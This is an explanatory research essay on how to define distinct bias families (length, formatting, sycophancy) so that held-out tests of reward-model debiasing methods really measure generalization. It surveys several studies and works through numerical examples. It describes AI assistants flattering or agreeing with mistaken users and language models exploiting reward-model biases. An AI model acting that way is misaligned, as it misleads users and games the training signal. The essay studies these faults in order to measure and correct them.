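# Defining distinct bias families for testing reward models on biases they were not trained against

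## What a bias family is and why a held-out test depends on it

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers train it on judgments about which of two responses is better, then use its scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several outputs. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is one of the main ways to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

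The language model learns to produce whatever scores well, so faults in the reward model tend to become faults in the assistant. One common fault is a bias, a tendency to score a response higher or lower for a feature that does not make it better. Extra length, bullet points and a confident tone are familiar examples. Researchers have published many methods for removing such biases, and they claim that some of these methods work even on biases nobody listed beforehand. To check this, an evaluator trains against some biases and measures whether others, withheld from training, shrink too. A bias family is a set of biases that the evaluator treats as one kind when deciding what to train against and what to withhold. If the withheld family is really the same as a trained one, a good result provides very little evidence that the method works on unlisted biases.

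### How a reward model learns from pairs

Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a record of which one the annotator chose. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and that sometimes both are wrong. Even when annotators rate their preference on a graded scale, developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary choice before training. The reward model is therefore trained on which response the annotator preferred, without the reasons for that preference.

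The usual way to fit scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that annotators made. The formula uses only the gap, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. A single score therefore has no meaning, so any measurement of bias has to compare scores.

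The training objective rewards a model for scoring the preferred answer higher, whatever feature produces the gap. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) divides the features of an answer into causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, which determine its quality, and spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, which correlate with annotators' choices without determining quality. Standard training has no term that separates the two. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the training data of several widely used open reward models. When only one response contained a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. Some of those lists presumably belonged to better answers, but the choices alone cannot show how many.

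A reward model can learn a bias from surprisingly little data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that added two kinds of biased pairs to a clean dataset. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the responses were identical except that the preferred one was in bold. Another 1.4% favored lists in a similar way. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on this mixture favored bold responses 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, probably because only formatting could explain the preferences in the added pairs and the clean data did not counteract the bias.

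Lambert considers verbosity and formatting habits easier for developers to detect and mitigate at this stage than sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them instead of telling the truth. Sycophancy reflects something in the annotators, and labeling instructions seldom mention it.

### When a feature becomes a bias

A feature is a property of a text that anyone can check for without a reward model. Whether it is a bias depends on a particular reward model and a standard of quality. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) gives a definition that a program can compute. It uses pairs of versions of the same response, edited to differ in a chosen feature and as little else as possible. For a feature A, R(A) is the average amount by which the reward model scores the version with the feature above the version without it. J(A) is the share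 of pairs in which a judge favors the version with the feature, counting ties as half. The feature is a bias when R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that the reward model gives the version with the feature a higher score on average, but the judge more often prefers the version without it. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model standing in for human raters, so its errors can affect which features count as biases.

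This definition covers only features that reward models overrate, but a model can also underrate the same feature. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave reward models correct and incorrect answers to grade-school math questions and varied how wordy the correct ones were. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against length bias, picked it less often when it was wordy. These are opposite length biases, so a correction that simply lowers the scores of long answers would reduce the older model's bias but worsen that of the newer models.

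The biases a reward model shows also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. On a broad mixture of prompts, it favored only one of them, bold text, but on requests for how-to guides it also strongly favored lists.

A bias test should not require every suspect feature to have no effect on the score. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare a director's name in a film review with the word "not". The name is irrelevant to whether the review is positive, so a good classifier should ignore it. The word "not" doesn't determine whether the review is positive by itself, but a reader needs it to tell. Bold text is mostly like the director's name. Confidence is more like "not", because its proper effect depends on whether the answer is true. Fein and colleagues give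 an ordering that should hold for any reward model that can do the task: a direct correct answer scores at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. A method that makes scores insensitive to a feature would work well for bold text but do harm for confidence, so an evaluator who groups both under "style" is asking for two incompatible behaviors.

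### One question and seven answers

Suppose a user writes, "Exercise is mostly good for losing weight, isn't it?" The table gives a plain answer and six edited versions of it, written for illustration.

| Version | Answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Exercise lowers blood pressure, strengthens bones and improves sleep. Its effect on weight is modest. | (15 words) |
| Padded | It is worth saying that exercise, as many people know, lowers blood pressure, strengthens bones and improves sleep, while its effect on weight is, all things considered, a modest one. | Length doubles, with no new facts |
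| Detailed | Exercise lowers blood pressure, strengthens bones and improves sleep. Its effect on weight is modest: half an hour of brisk walking burns about 150 calories, and many eat more afterwards. | Length doubles, with new facts |
| Bulleted | • Lowers blood pressure • Strengthens bones • Improves sleep • Modest effect on weight | List markers appear, and the order stays |
| Well ordered | Not mostly: its effect on weight is modest. The larger benefits are lower blood pressure, stronger bones and better sleep. | The answer to the question comes first, without list markers |
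| Sure of itself | Exercise definitely has only a modest effect on weight. | Certainty rises, and the answer still contradicts the user |
| Agreeing | You may well be right that weight loss is the main benefit. | The answer sides with the user, in a hesitant tone |

The padded and detailed answers have the same number of words. If a reward model raises both scores by the same amount, length alone could account for it. A larger rise for the detailed answer would suggest that the model rewards the facts in it. The same kind of comparison can separate the effect of bullets from that of good order, and the effect of certainty from that of agreement.

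In ordinary responses, length usually occurs with detail, formatting with organization, and confidence with sycophancy, so a change in one tends to bring a change in the other. Deliberate edits can also change several features at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues give sample edits of answers to a question about the benefits of exercise. The edit meant to add length also adds a recommended half hour a day, resistance training and the stress hormone cortisol, in noticeably more technical language, so a higher score could come from length, detail or jargon. Their flattering edit praises the user's question but also makes a more emphatic claim for exercise than the original did. The list edit isolates its feature much better, keeping the same three benefits in the same order. Wang and colleagues used three rewriting models from different providers to reduce this problem, but say they still cannot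 guarantee that a feature is fully separate from the changes that come with it.

### Three tests of generalization

Papers use "generalization" for at least three different tests. The least demanding uses new examples of the same bias. An evaluator might train a reward model against padding in math answers, then measure whether it favors padding in answers about cooking. A slightly harder test uses a new form of the bias, such as numbered lists after training against bullet points, or repetitive conclusions after training against wordy openings. The third test uses a new kind of bias. The evaluator would train against padding and bullets, then measure whether the reward model still favors answers that agree with a mistaken user.

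Fein and colleagues' work on math answers includes a clear case of testing on new examples. They found a direction in the reward models' internal activations that separated wordy from concise answers, removed it, and checked the effect on a general benchmark. They correctly call this out-of-distribution performance because the prompts were new, but the bias was still length.

Only a test on a new kind of bias gives evidence about biases nobody named in advance. A reward model that has merely stopped responding to list markers will pass a test on new lists, and quite possibly one on numbered lists, so neither test can distinguish this narrow fix from a general one. A model with only the narrow fix should fail a test of whether it favors responses that agree with the user.

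Some published claims need this stronger test. Srivastava and colleagues build their training pairs without specifying any spurious features, and they argue that this protects against far more of them than anyone could list. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses internal features tied to style, and its abstract says that results on one controlled non-format bias suggest generalization across bias types. One additional bias provides some evidence for that claim, but not much. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a program generates descriptions of what drives a reward model's choices, and developers keep those that look unrelated to quality, then retrain the model using rejected responses with those features added. No one has to name the biases beforehand, but they are listed before retraining, so measuring them afterwards tests the model on new examples of known biases.

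### Two ways to divide badly

If an evaluator divides biases too finely, the withheld family may be a relabeled variant, a bias that differs in name from a trained one but draws on the same feature or learned response of the reward model. A method that has only removed the trained bias thoroughly will then appear to generalize. A search by Wang and colleagues shows how this could happen. On questions about made-up events, it turned up two separate candidate biases, quoting a named official and claiming to have just run a search and found something. The researchers suspected that the quotations were part of a broader bias, so they tested invented details in general. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, though the judge favored the invented version in only 15.6% of comparisons. They concluded that a description found this way may be a special case of a more general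 bias, or a feature that usually accompanies it. Someone who trained against invented quotations and withheld invented search results might therefore be testing on the same bias they trained against.

If families are too broad, they group unlike biases together, and the average hides which ones improved. The same search contains a small example. While it refined one idea about typography, the average score change was −0.40 for spelling mistakes, −0.76 for doubled words, +0.91 for extra spaces between words and +0.41 for triple spaces. If all four were grouped in a "careless typing" family, the mean would be 0.04, which looks like no effect. The four figures are rough because they come from separate training batches, but two are negative and two are positive.

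Retraining results can mislead in the same way. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on edited pairs in which the biased version loses, and measured how often the model disagreed with a majority of human raters. Average disagreement across five biases fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attributed the increases to overcorrection, since the original models had favored flattering answers less than people did and lists about as much. That explanation is plausible, but the average alone would have given no reason to look for it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports a similar split. On pairs where the better response had less of a given feature, accuracy improved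 for length and exclamation marks and fell for paragraph breaks, while overall performance held steady.

Several kinds of evidence can help decide whether two biases differ. Published lists show which biases other researchers treat separately. Theory establishes when data can separate two correlated features. It also distinguishes direct reliance (how much the score changes with a feature when the other measured features stay fixed) from total association (how much it changes when they can vary too). Edited pairs test whether the score responds to one feature when the feature it usually occurs with is held fixed. Measurements inside a reward model can show whether the same components respond to both features. Training against one bias and then measuring the other shows how much the effect transfers between them, which is what a held-out test relies on.

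## How published studies group and name biases

An evaluator choosing a bias family to withhold will probably start from published lists. Those lists share many names, but the same name often covers different tests, and the same feature often appears under different names. The table below compares six studies of reward models, including *SteerRM* and the three that introduce CIRM, DIR and CausalRM. CIRM, from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, suppresses selected neurons while a reward model scores a response. DIR, from *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trains a reward model to carry less information about a bias that the developer has labeled. CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), aims to remove biases that nobody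 has labeled.

| Study or method | Biases covered | Length | Formatting | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Length, structure, jargon, sycophancy, vagueness | Wordier rewrites; number of tokens | Lists only, under the name "structure" | Agreeing with or validating the user's opinions |
| CIRM | Length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the question, exclamation marks, bold text | Number of characters | Paragraph breaks and bold text, as two biases | Absent |
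| Fein and colleagues | Length, uncertainty, position, sycophancy, model style | Wordy and concise versions of correct math answers | Absent | Preferring an answer that the user suggested |
| DIR | Length, sycophancy, format | Which of two responses is longer | Bold text and lists, as one bias | The opening "Yes, you are right." |
| CausalRM | Length, sycophancy | Score across groups of shorter and longer responses | Absent | The opening "Sure, here is the response:" |
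| *SteerRM* | Markdown formatting, politeness | Absent | All Markdown markup, as one bias | Absent, though politeness comes close |

The researchers chose these biases for practical reasons. Bharadwaj and colleagues picked features that are common in text written by language models. CIRM uses five features that a program can count and that models exploited in earlier studies or in the researchers' own experiments. Fein and colleagues took three biases from earlier work and added two that they describe as new for reward models. One is position, a preference for an answer because of where it appears among the options. The other is model style, a tendency to score text higher or lower depending on how typical it is of a particular language model. These are sensible ways to find biases worth studying, but they don't ensure that any two biases on a list are distinct.

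Some entries are connected by their definitions. CIRM measures overlap as the number of words a response shares with the question, divided by the number of words in the response (strictly, tokens, the word fragments a model reads). A 20-word answer that shares six words with the question has an overlap of 30%. Adding 40 words that don't appear in the question lowers the overlap to 10%. Changing a response's length therefore usually changes this kind of overlap too, so researchers who train against length and withhold overlap would need to rule out this effect before claiming to have tested a new bias.

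Paragraph breaks are similarly hard to separate from length, since longer answers tend to have more of them. The CIRM researchers compared their method with a plain length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points per character regardless of paragraph breaks. For one of their two reward models, the penalty raised accuracy from 75.63% to 86.57% on pairs in which the better response had fewer paragraph breaks. The better response in many of those pairs may also have been shorter, which would explain the gain. Someone who treated paragraph breaks as a withheld family could therefore mistake the effect of penalizing length for generalization.

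Lists can also exaggerate how much biases differ when each bias is tested on different prompts. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure and jargon on 100 general questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, and for vagueness they used 100 questions related to research on language processing. Different prompts make sense here, since testing sycophancy requires a user opinion for the model to agree with. But if a method reduces length bias and not sycophancy, the difference might come from the prompts as well as the biases.

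### Four tests called sycophancy

Bharadwaj and colleagues define sycophancy as agreeing with or validating the user's opinions and assumptions. Their test questions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", fit this definition. Their sample edit about exercise fits it less well, because it praises a neutral question from a user who has offered no opinion. A reward model could favor answers like these for the praise, the agreement or both.

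Fein and colleagues change the user's message but not the answers. The user asks a question that has a known answer and suggests one of the options, and the reward model scores the options as before. The researchers keep only the questions that the reward model answers correctly when the user suggests nothing. If it then switches to the user's wrong answer, ignorance is an unlikely explanation, and so is flattering language in the answers, because their wording stays the same. The researchers call this a simplified model of sycophancy and acknowledge that it doesn't cover every form.

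The DIR paper describes sycophancy as agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, but its experiment uses only one sentence, "Yes, you are right." The researchers insert it at the start of some training responses, and in several conditions they put it mostly on the preferred ones. At test time, they add it to the worse response in each pair. In the most heavily altered condition, 80% of the training data carried the sentence, and it appeared on the preferred response 70% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on this data chose the better response in 86.4% of unaltered test pairs, but in only 79.7% when the worse response opened with the sentence. With DIR, the figures were 87.2% and 86.2%, so the reward model depended less on the sentence. As the paper describes it, though, the insertion doesn't depend on whether the user has claimed anything, so the user may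 often have said nothing that could be right or wrong.

Yang and colleagues also define sycophancy as agreeing with the user instead of giving reliable or truthful answers, and test it with an inserted phrase, "Sure, here is the response:". They added the phrase to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, then to a random 30% of the test responses. On test data similar to the training data, an ordinary reward model trained this way was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than the same kind of model trained on clean data and tested without the phrase. CausalRM lost 1.7 points. The phrase signals that the assistant will do as asked, but doesn't express agreement or disagreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers' heading for these results refers to sycophantic phrasing, which describes the test better than "sycophancy" does.

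An evaluator who relied on the name would make two opposite mistakes with these tests. Suppose a developer trains a reward model to ignore "Yes, you are right." and withholds "Sure, here is the response:" for testing. The evaluator might treat these as different biases because the wording differs, but both are stock openings that say nothing about the subject, so a model could pass by learning to discount stock openings. If the developer instead withholds a test in which a user suggests a wrong answer, the evaluator might reject it as a repeat because both biases are called "sycophancy". This second test is probably more informative, because learning to ignore an opening sentence doesn't help a reward model when the answers have no such sentence.

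### One feature under several names

Published studies use "length" and "verbosity" inconsistently. Bharadwaj and colleagues use them as two names for the same bias, which their title calls "fluff", meaning verbose and uninformative writing. The introduction to *SteerRM* lists them separately among superficial features. Fein and colleagues describe their length test as varying information density, because a language model expands an answer from about 171 words to about 477 while keeping it correct. Other researchers might call the same edit padding or elaboration. A developer could train against "length", withhold "verbosity" for testing and cite published work for both names, even though the edited pairs might be almost identical.

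The different names point to a real distinction, but they don't follow it reliably. A character count treats a paragraph of new facts and a paragraph of repetition alike, while "fluff" applies only to the repetition. The DIR paper notes that annotators favor informative answers and that these tend to be long, but the label its method uses records only which response is longer. Anyone comparing two length biases therefore has to look at the edited pairs or the measuring program, because the names don't show whether the extra words add anything.

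Studies classify cheerful openings under different biases. The CIRM researchers count exclamation marks and give "Sure!" as their example. Yang and colleagues treat an opening that begins with "Sure" as sycophancy. *SteerRM* inserted phrases such as "glad to help" and called the bias politeness. An answer that opens with "Sure! Glad to help." would show all three. A reward model might respond separately to the punctuation, the promise to comply and the friendly tone, or it might have learned a single preference for eager openings. In the second case, the three biases would belong to one family, and withholding any one of them from training would test very little.

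### One withheld bias under two lists

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on edited pairs in which the version with a bulleted list always loses, and keeps bold text out of the training data. The model prefers the bold version in 80% of test pairs before this training and 55% afterwards, close to the 50% expected of a model that ignores bold.

An evaluator who follows Bharadwaj and colleagues would count this as a result on a new kind of bias. Their "structure" bias covers bulleted and numbered lists, their detection program checks only for list formatting, and none of their five biases includes bold text. An evaluator who follows DIR would reach the opposite conclusion, because DIR puts bold text and lists together under "format", so the developer has trained on one example of a family and tested on another. *SteerRM* leads to the same conclusion as DIR, because it chose which internal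 features to suppress by comparing Markdown answers with copies that had no headings, bullets, bold text or other markup.

The reward model and the 25-point improvement are the same in each case, so the choice of list alone decides whether the developer can claim generalization. Published results offer some help with that choice. The reward model that Wang and colleagues tested favored lists on a narrower range of prompts than it favored bold text, which is a reason to treat the two biases as separate, at least for that model. DIR reduced the preference for bold text to 51.2% and the preference for lists to 52.0%, but the researchers trained against both at once, so the results can't show whether removing one would have removed the other.

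### A rule for merging biases

Few researchers state a rule for deciding when two biases are the same. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives one, developed mainly for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of examples, proposes surface patterns that might act as shortcuts, and writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Many proposals repeat one another, so the method merges two patterns if their descriptions are similar and they apply to enough of the same examples.

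The method measures shared examples by Jaccard similarity, the number of examples that fit both patterns divided by the number that fit at least one. If 400 responses contain lists, 500 contain bold text and 300 contain both, then 600 contain at least one and the similarity is 300/600, or 0.5. Requiring shared examples as well as similar descriptions prevents the method from merging patterns that sound alike but apply to different texts. A later step groups patterns that tend to occur together, regardless of their descriptions, and keeps the highest-scoring one from each group.

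This works well for removing duplicates from a long list. If a developer had trained against "length" and withheld "verbosity", it would have caught the overlap, provided the two programs picked out mostly the same responses. It is less useful for features that occur together in ordinary responses, such as length and detail. The later step might discard one of them even if a reward model responds to each differently. The rule can also separate two patterns when a reward model responds to both in the same way. Invented quotations from officials and invented search results may seldom appear in the same answer, but Wang and colleagues found signs that both belong to a broader preference for made-up details.

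The rule has these limits because it relies on which examples the patterns share in a dataset, but a bias depends on the model. Ravuru and Srivastava seem aware of this and add a second check after merging. They edit each pattern out of a text without changing the meaning, then measure whether the classifier's prediction changes. On a standard dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the check confirmed nine of ten patterns for the classifier BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a similar classifier. If two models trained on the same data rely on different shortcuts, a list of bias families made for one reward model may not suit another.

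### Claims of reach beyond the trained biases

Several of these papers present evidence that a method also works on biases it was not built for. For each paper, an evaluator would want to know which bias the researchers withheld, how broad it was, and whether they explained why they considered it distinct.

The claim that SteerRM generalizes across bias types rests on its politeness test. The researchers took 200 pairs of math and coding answers in plain text and had a language model add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answer in each pair. One reward model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%, which is ten more pairs judged correctly. The researchers don't report the corrected model's accuracy on the pairs without polite phrases, so a general improvement could account for some of the gain.

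A larger problem for the claim is that the researchers didn't withhold politeness. They generated new pairs that differed only in politeness, used them to find the internal features that respond to it, and suppressed those features. The result suggests that a developer can repeat the procedure for another bias after naming it and collecting examples. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the method generalizes to an unlisted bias. To test generalization, the researchers could have suppressed only the formatting features and then run the politeness test. Politeness would be a reasonable choice because removing Markdown symbols leaves a polite phrase intact, though the researchers don't themselves argue that the two biases are distinct.

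The DIR experiments came close to testing a reward model on a bias it was not trained against. DIR attaches a small classifier to the reward model and trains it to predict the bias label from the model's internal representation of a pair, so every bias it targets needs a label during training. The reward model learns to predict annotators' choices while making the classifier's task harder. In one experiment, the researchers trained one version against length alone and another against both length and sycophancy, using the same data with inserted sentences. They also trained a third against sycophancy alone. In the main results, they don't test the length-only version for sycophancy or measure how strongly the sycophancy-only version's scores follow length. Either comparison would have withheld an entire bias, and the researchers had already trained the models they needed.

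CausalRM needs no bias labels. It splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. A second scorer is trained to predict annotators' choices from the other part, and the reward model is trained to make that scorer fail. This is meant to put whatever matters to quality in the first part and everything else in the second. Since the method targets no particular bias, every bias in the tests is in some sense withheld, and the strength of the evidence depends on how varied those biases are. Yang and colleagues test length and one opening phrase, which they call representative, but don't discuss how different the two are. Length and a stock opening are probably distinct, but both are simple surface features, so the results give little evidence on whether the method would help when a user suggests a wrong answer.

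It is also unclear why CausalRM succeeded with the opening phrase. The phrase predicted annotators' choices in the altered training data, so the training objective favors keeping it in the part of the reward model that determines the score. The method also penalizes that part for carrying too much information. This penalty may have removed the phrase, but it might not remove a bias that predicts the choices more strongly.

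Srivastava and colleagues make the broadest claim for their method, Crome, which also trains without a list of spurious features. They first ask a language model which qualities matter in an answer, such as accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The researchers also attach pairs of answers to unrelated questions and label each pair a tie. Before training, they discard the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and confidently.

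The tied pairs teach the reward model not to reward features that merely accompany quality. Suppose that the clearer of two answers to a question about tides is also longer. It deserves a higher score, but the reward model could mistakenly learn to reward its length. The tied pair puts the same two answers under a question about tax law, where neither is useful. This teaches the model to score them equally despite the difference in length, without anyone having to name length as a bias.

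Srivastava and colleagues report improvements of up to 5.4% in average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and up to 13.2% in its safety category. They also report better results on reWordBench, which checks whether a reward model's judgments hold when the text is reworded. Both results are encouraging, but RewardBench groups its questions by task (chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning), so an evaluator can't tell from a higher average which biases shrank. A large reduction in one bias and no change in another could produce the same score as a modest reduction in both.

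The design of the tied pairs is a reason to expect such a difference. An answer keeps its length and bold text when the question changes, but whether it agrees with the user depends on what the user said. If an answer agrees with a user who dislikes modern art, and the question is replaced with one about tax law, the answer no longer agrees with the user, so a tie on that pair can't teach the reward model to ignore agreement. Crome's other pairs may help, since an answer rewritten to be less accurate might also agree with a mistaken user, and the reward model would learn to score it lower. Even so, Crome seems likely to work more reliably on formatting than on agreement. An evaluator could check this by testing a Crome-trained reward model on questions where the user suggests the wrong answer, as Fein and colleagues do, and on pairs that differ only in bold text.

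## What theory says about separating correlated features

An evaluator who distrusts the published names of biases could instead train a reward model against one bias and measure whether its score also depends less on another feature. This check can mislead when the features are correlated, even if every measurement is accurate, because it can confuse the score's direct reliance on a feature with its total association with that feature. Comparing the padded and detailed answers about exercise comes close to measuring direct reliance on detail, because length is held fixed. Comparing ordinary detailed answers with ordinary vague ones measures total association, because the detailed ones are usually also longer.

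### An apparent gain on a withheld bias

Suppose a reward model's score depends on two features, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

score = 1.0 × length + 0.2 × detail.

Suppose also that the correlation between length and detail, written ρ, is 0.8. An answer one standard deviation above average in detail is then, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above average in length. Its expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.0 point above average. Direct reliance on detail accounts for only 0.2 of this total association.

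Now suppose a developer trains against length and removes the length term completely. The total association of detail falls from 1.0 to 0.2. If the evaluator had held detail out as an untrained bias, this drop would look like an 80% improvement, even though the reward model still rewards detail exactly as much as before.

The correlation doesn't need to be high for this to happen. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ. Its last two columns concern the precision of a test that holds length fixed.

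| Correlation ρ | Total association of detail before | After removing length | Apparent improvement | Variance in detail left with length fixed | Responses needed, relative to ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 times |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.91 | 1.1 times |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 83% | 0.10 | 10.3 times |

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the example. The paper estimates direct reliance by linear regression on the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses on which an evaluator measures biases. If a developer subtracts one feature's estimated contribution from the score, direct reliance on that feature becomes zero on the audit distribution, and direct reliance on every other listed feature stays the same. Total associations can still change,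 as the one for detail did in the example.

The size of the change also depends on the units. Removing the length term shrinks the standard deviation of the scores from 1.17 to 0.20. If the evaluator rescales the new scores to their original spread, the direct reliance on detail rises from 0.2 to 1.17. The same training could therefore appear to reduce the bias by 80%, leave it unchanged or multiply it almost sixfold. The contrast would be smaller for a real reward model, whose scores depend on many other features, but it is still a good reason to report the spread of scores before and after a correction, as Lamparth and colleagues advise.

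Both quantities should be measured across responses to the same prompt, because only score differences within a prompt are meaningful and difficult questions may get longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues' version of direct reliance does this by subtracting each prompt's average from the features and the scores.

### The cost of holding one feature fixed

Measuring direct reliance avoids the false improvement, but it requires responses in which detail varies while length doesn't. If detail and length have correlation ρ, holding length fixed leaves a share 1 − ρ² of detail's variance, which is 0.36 at ρ = 0.8 and about 0.10 at ρ = 0.95. The standard error of the estimated reliance is proportional to 1/√(1 − ρ²).

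Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 responses with a reward model, and the variation in scores not explained by length and detail has a standard deviation of one point. If length and detail have a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval around a direct reliance on detail of 0.2 runs from about 0.10 to 0.30. At a correlation of 0.95, it runs from about 0 to 0.40, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the reward model ignores detail or relies on it twice as much as it does. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) likewise say that, when learning from preferences, separating the effects of strongly correlated factors requires a lot of data and is impossible if the correlation is perfect.

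With more than two features, ρ² becomes the share of a feature's variance that all the others jointly predict. Adding a feature can raise that share but cannot lower it, so an evaluator who splits length into repetition, caveats, examples and background will tend to measure each one less precisely from the same responses. But leaving out a feature can bias the estimates for the others. In the example, leaving out detail raises the estimated reliance on length from 1.0 to 1.16, because the estimate also includes the effect of the detail that accompanies length.

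### What the formal conditions rule out

Lamparth and colleagues define a feature map as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, such as a word count or a rating of how confident the response sounds. They collect the chosen features into a list and compute its Gram matrix, which holds the average product of every pair of features over the audit distribution. For length and detail the matrix is

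G = [ 1, ρ ; ρ, 1 ].

They require this matrix to be positive definite, meaning that no feature is an exact weighted sum of the others. Direct reliance then has a unique value, G⁻¹ times the vector of total associations. In the example, the total associations are 1.16 for length and 1.0 for detail, so direct reliance is 1.0 for length and 0.2 for detail. If the two features were identical, 0.6 × length + 0.6 × detail would give every response the same score as 1.0 × length + 0.2 × detail, and it would be impossible to say which feature the reward model relied on.

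The researchers say this condition ensures that the features capture distinct attributes, but it excludes only exact redundancy. The two-feature matrix is positive definite for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1. A word count and a character count with a correlation of 0.99 would pass, although few people would call them separate biases. An evaluator could divide length into dozens of nearly identical measures and still meet the condition, so it doesn't determine how finely to divide biases.

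A second, more demanding condition is what Lamparth and colleagues call feature realizability. For almost every response and every feature, some other response must differ in that feature but match on all the rest. They say this condition is fragile for features that count items within a response. Length limits how far such counts can vary, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks. Detail has the same problem if an evaluator measures it by counting facts. The researchers expect the condition to hold approximately for sycophancy and confidence, which they measure as yes-or-no labels or as ratings of the whole response.

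Realizability means that a writer could change one feature without the other, but it does not establish how a reward model responds to either change. A reward model can have one learned response to two features that are easy to edit separately. Withholding one of them would then still test a relabeled variant of the other.

Lamparth and colleagues also divide features into two classes by their relation to true quality. A feature is spurious if it gives no further information about average quality once the prompt and the other listed features are known, and structurally relevant otherwise. A feature's class therefore depends on which other features are listed. Suppose quality depends on detail and not on length. Length is spurious if detail is on the list, but if the evaluator removes detail, length helps predict quality and becomes structurally relevant, even though the responses are the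 same. An evaluator can't use this definition to decide how to divide the features, because they have to be divided before it can be applied.

### What annotators' choices leave open

Even a precise estimate of direct reliance doesn't show how much of that reliance is a mistake. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally detailed answers 73% of the time. They may find the longer answer easier to follow, or they may skim both and take length as a sign of effort, and their choices alone don't show which.

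*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that this kind of ambiguity can occur. It models a choice as depending on three things: how much the annotator values each option, how attentive the annotator is, and a default that can favor one option regardless of value. For any set of values, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Without a further assumption about attention or defaults, the ambiguity remains even with more comparisons of the same kind, a larger reward model or a prior belief about the values.

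Robot-task experiments in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), using between 200 and 2,000 comparisons, give some support to the point about data. Standard methods improved slightly and then plateaued, which the paper attributes to the extra comparisons reinforcing reliance on spurious features. A method that also used annotators' reasons continued to benefit from more data. Robot tasks are very different from chatbot answers, but reasons supply the information that a bare choice omits.

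Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the assumptions needed to draw causal conclusions from preference data. Two matter most here. The people who judge one kind of response must not differ systematically from the people who judge another, and every combination of the relevant factors must be possible. In their example of the first assumption failing, medical experts ask specialized questions, receive answers full of jargon, and also prefer such answers. If users write their own prompts, the data can't separate the effect of jargon from the effect of expertise. For length and detail, the second assumption requires both short detailed answers and long empty ones, which ordinary language models may rarely produce.

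*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on ties, or pairs of equally good responses, reduces reliance on spurious features overall. That work attributes the reliance to preference data that favors the feature on average and to a correlation between the feature and real quality. Crome also trains on ties, which it creates by swapping the question. For answers to the same question, someone has to judge that the two are equal, and an annotator who overvalues length may not recognize a tie between a long answer and a short one.

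### Why length is hard to treat as one feature

Lamparth and colleagues treat length as the result of several mechanisms. An answer may be longer because it is more complete, which improves it, because it includes qualifications that reflect the model's uncertainty, or because of how it treats the user's opinion. These mechanisms can affect the score in opposite directions: completeness tends to raise it, while the researchers cite evidence that some reward models penalize hedging even when the answer is correct.

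A correction based on length alone would lower the scores of the padded and detailed exercise answers equally, so it would remove some of the credit for useful information along with some of the bias.

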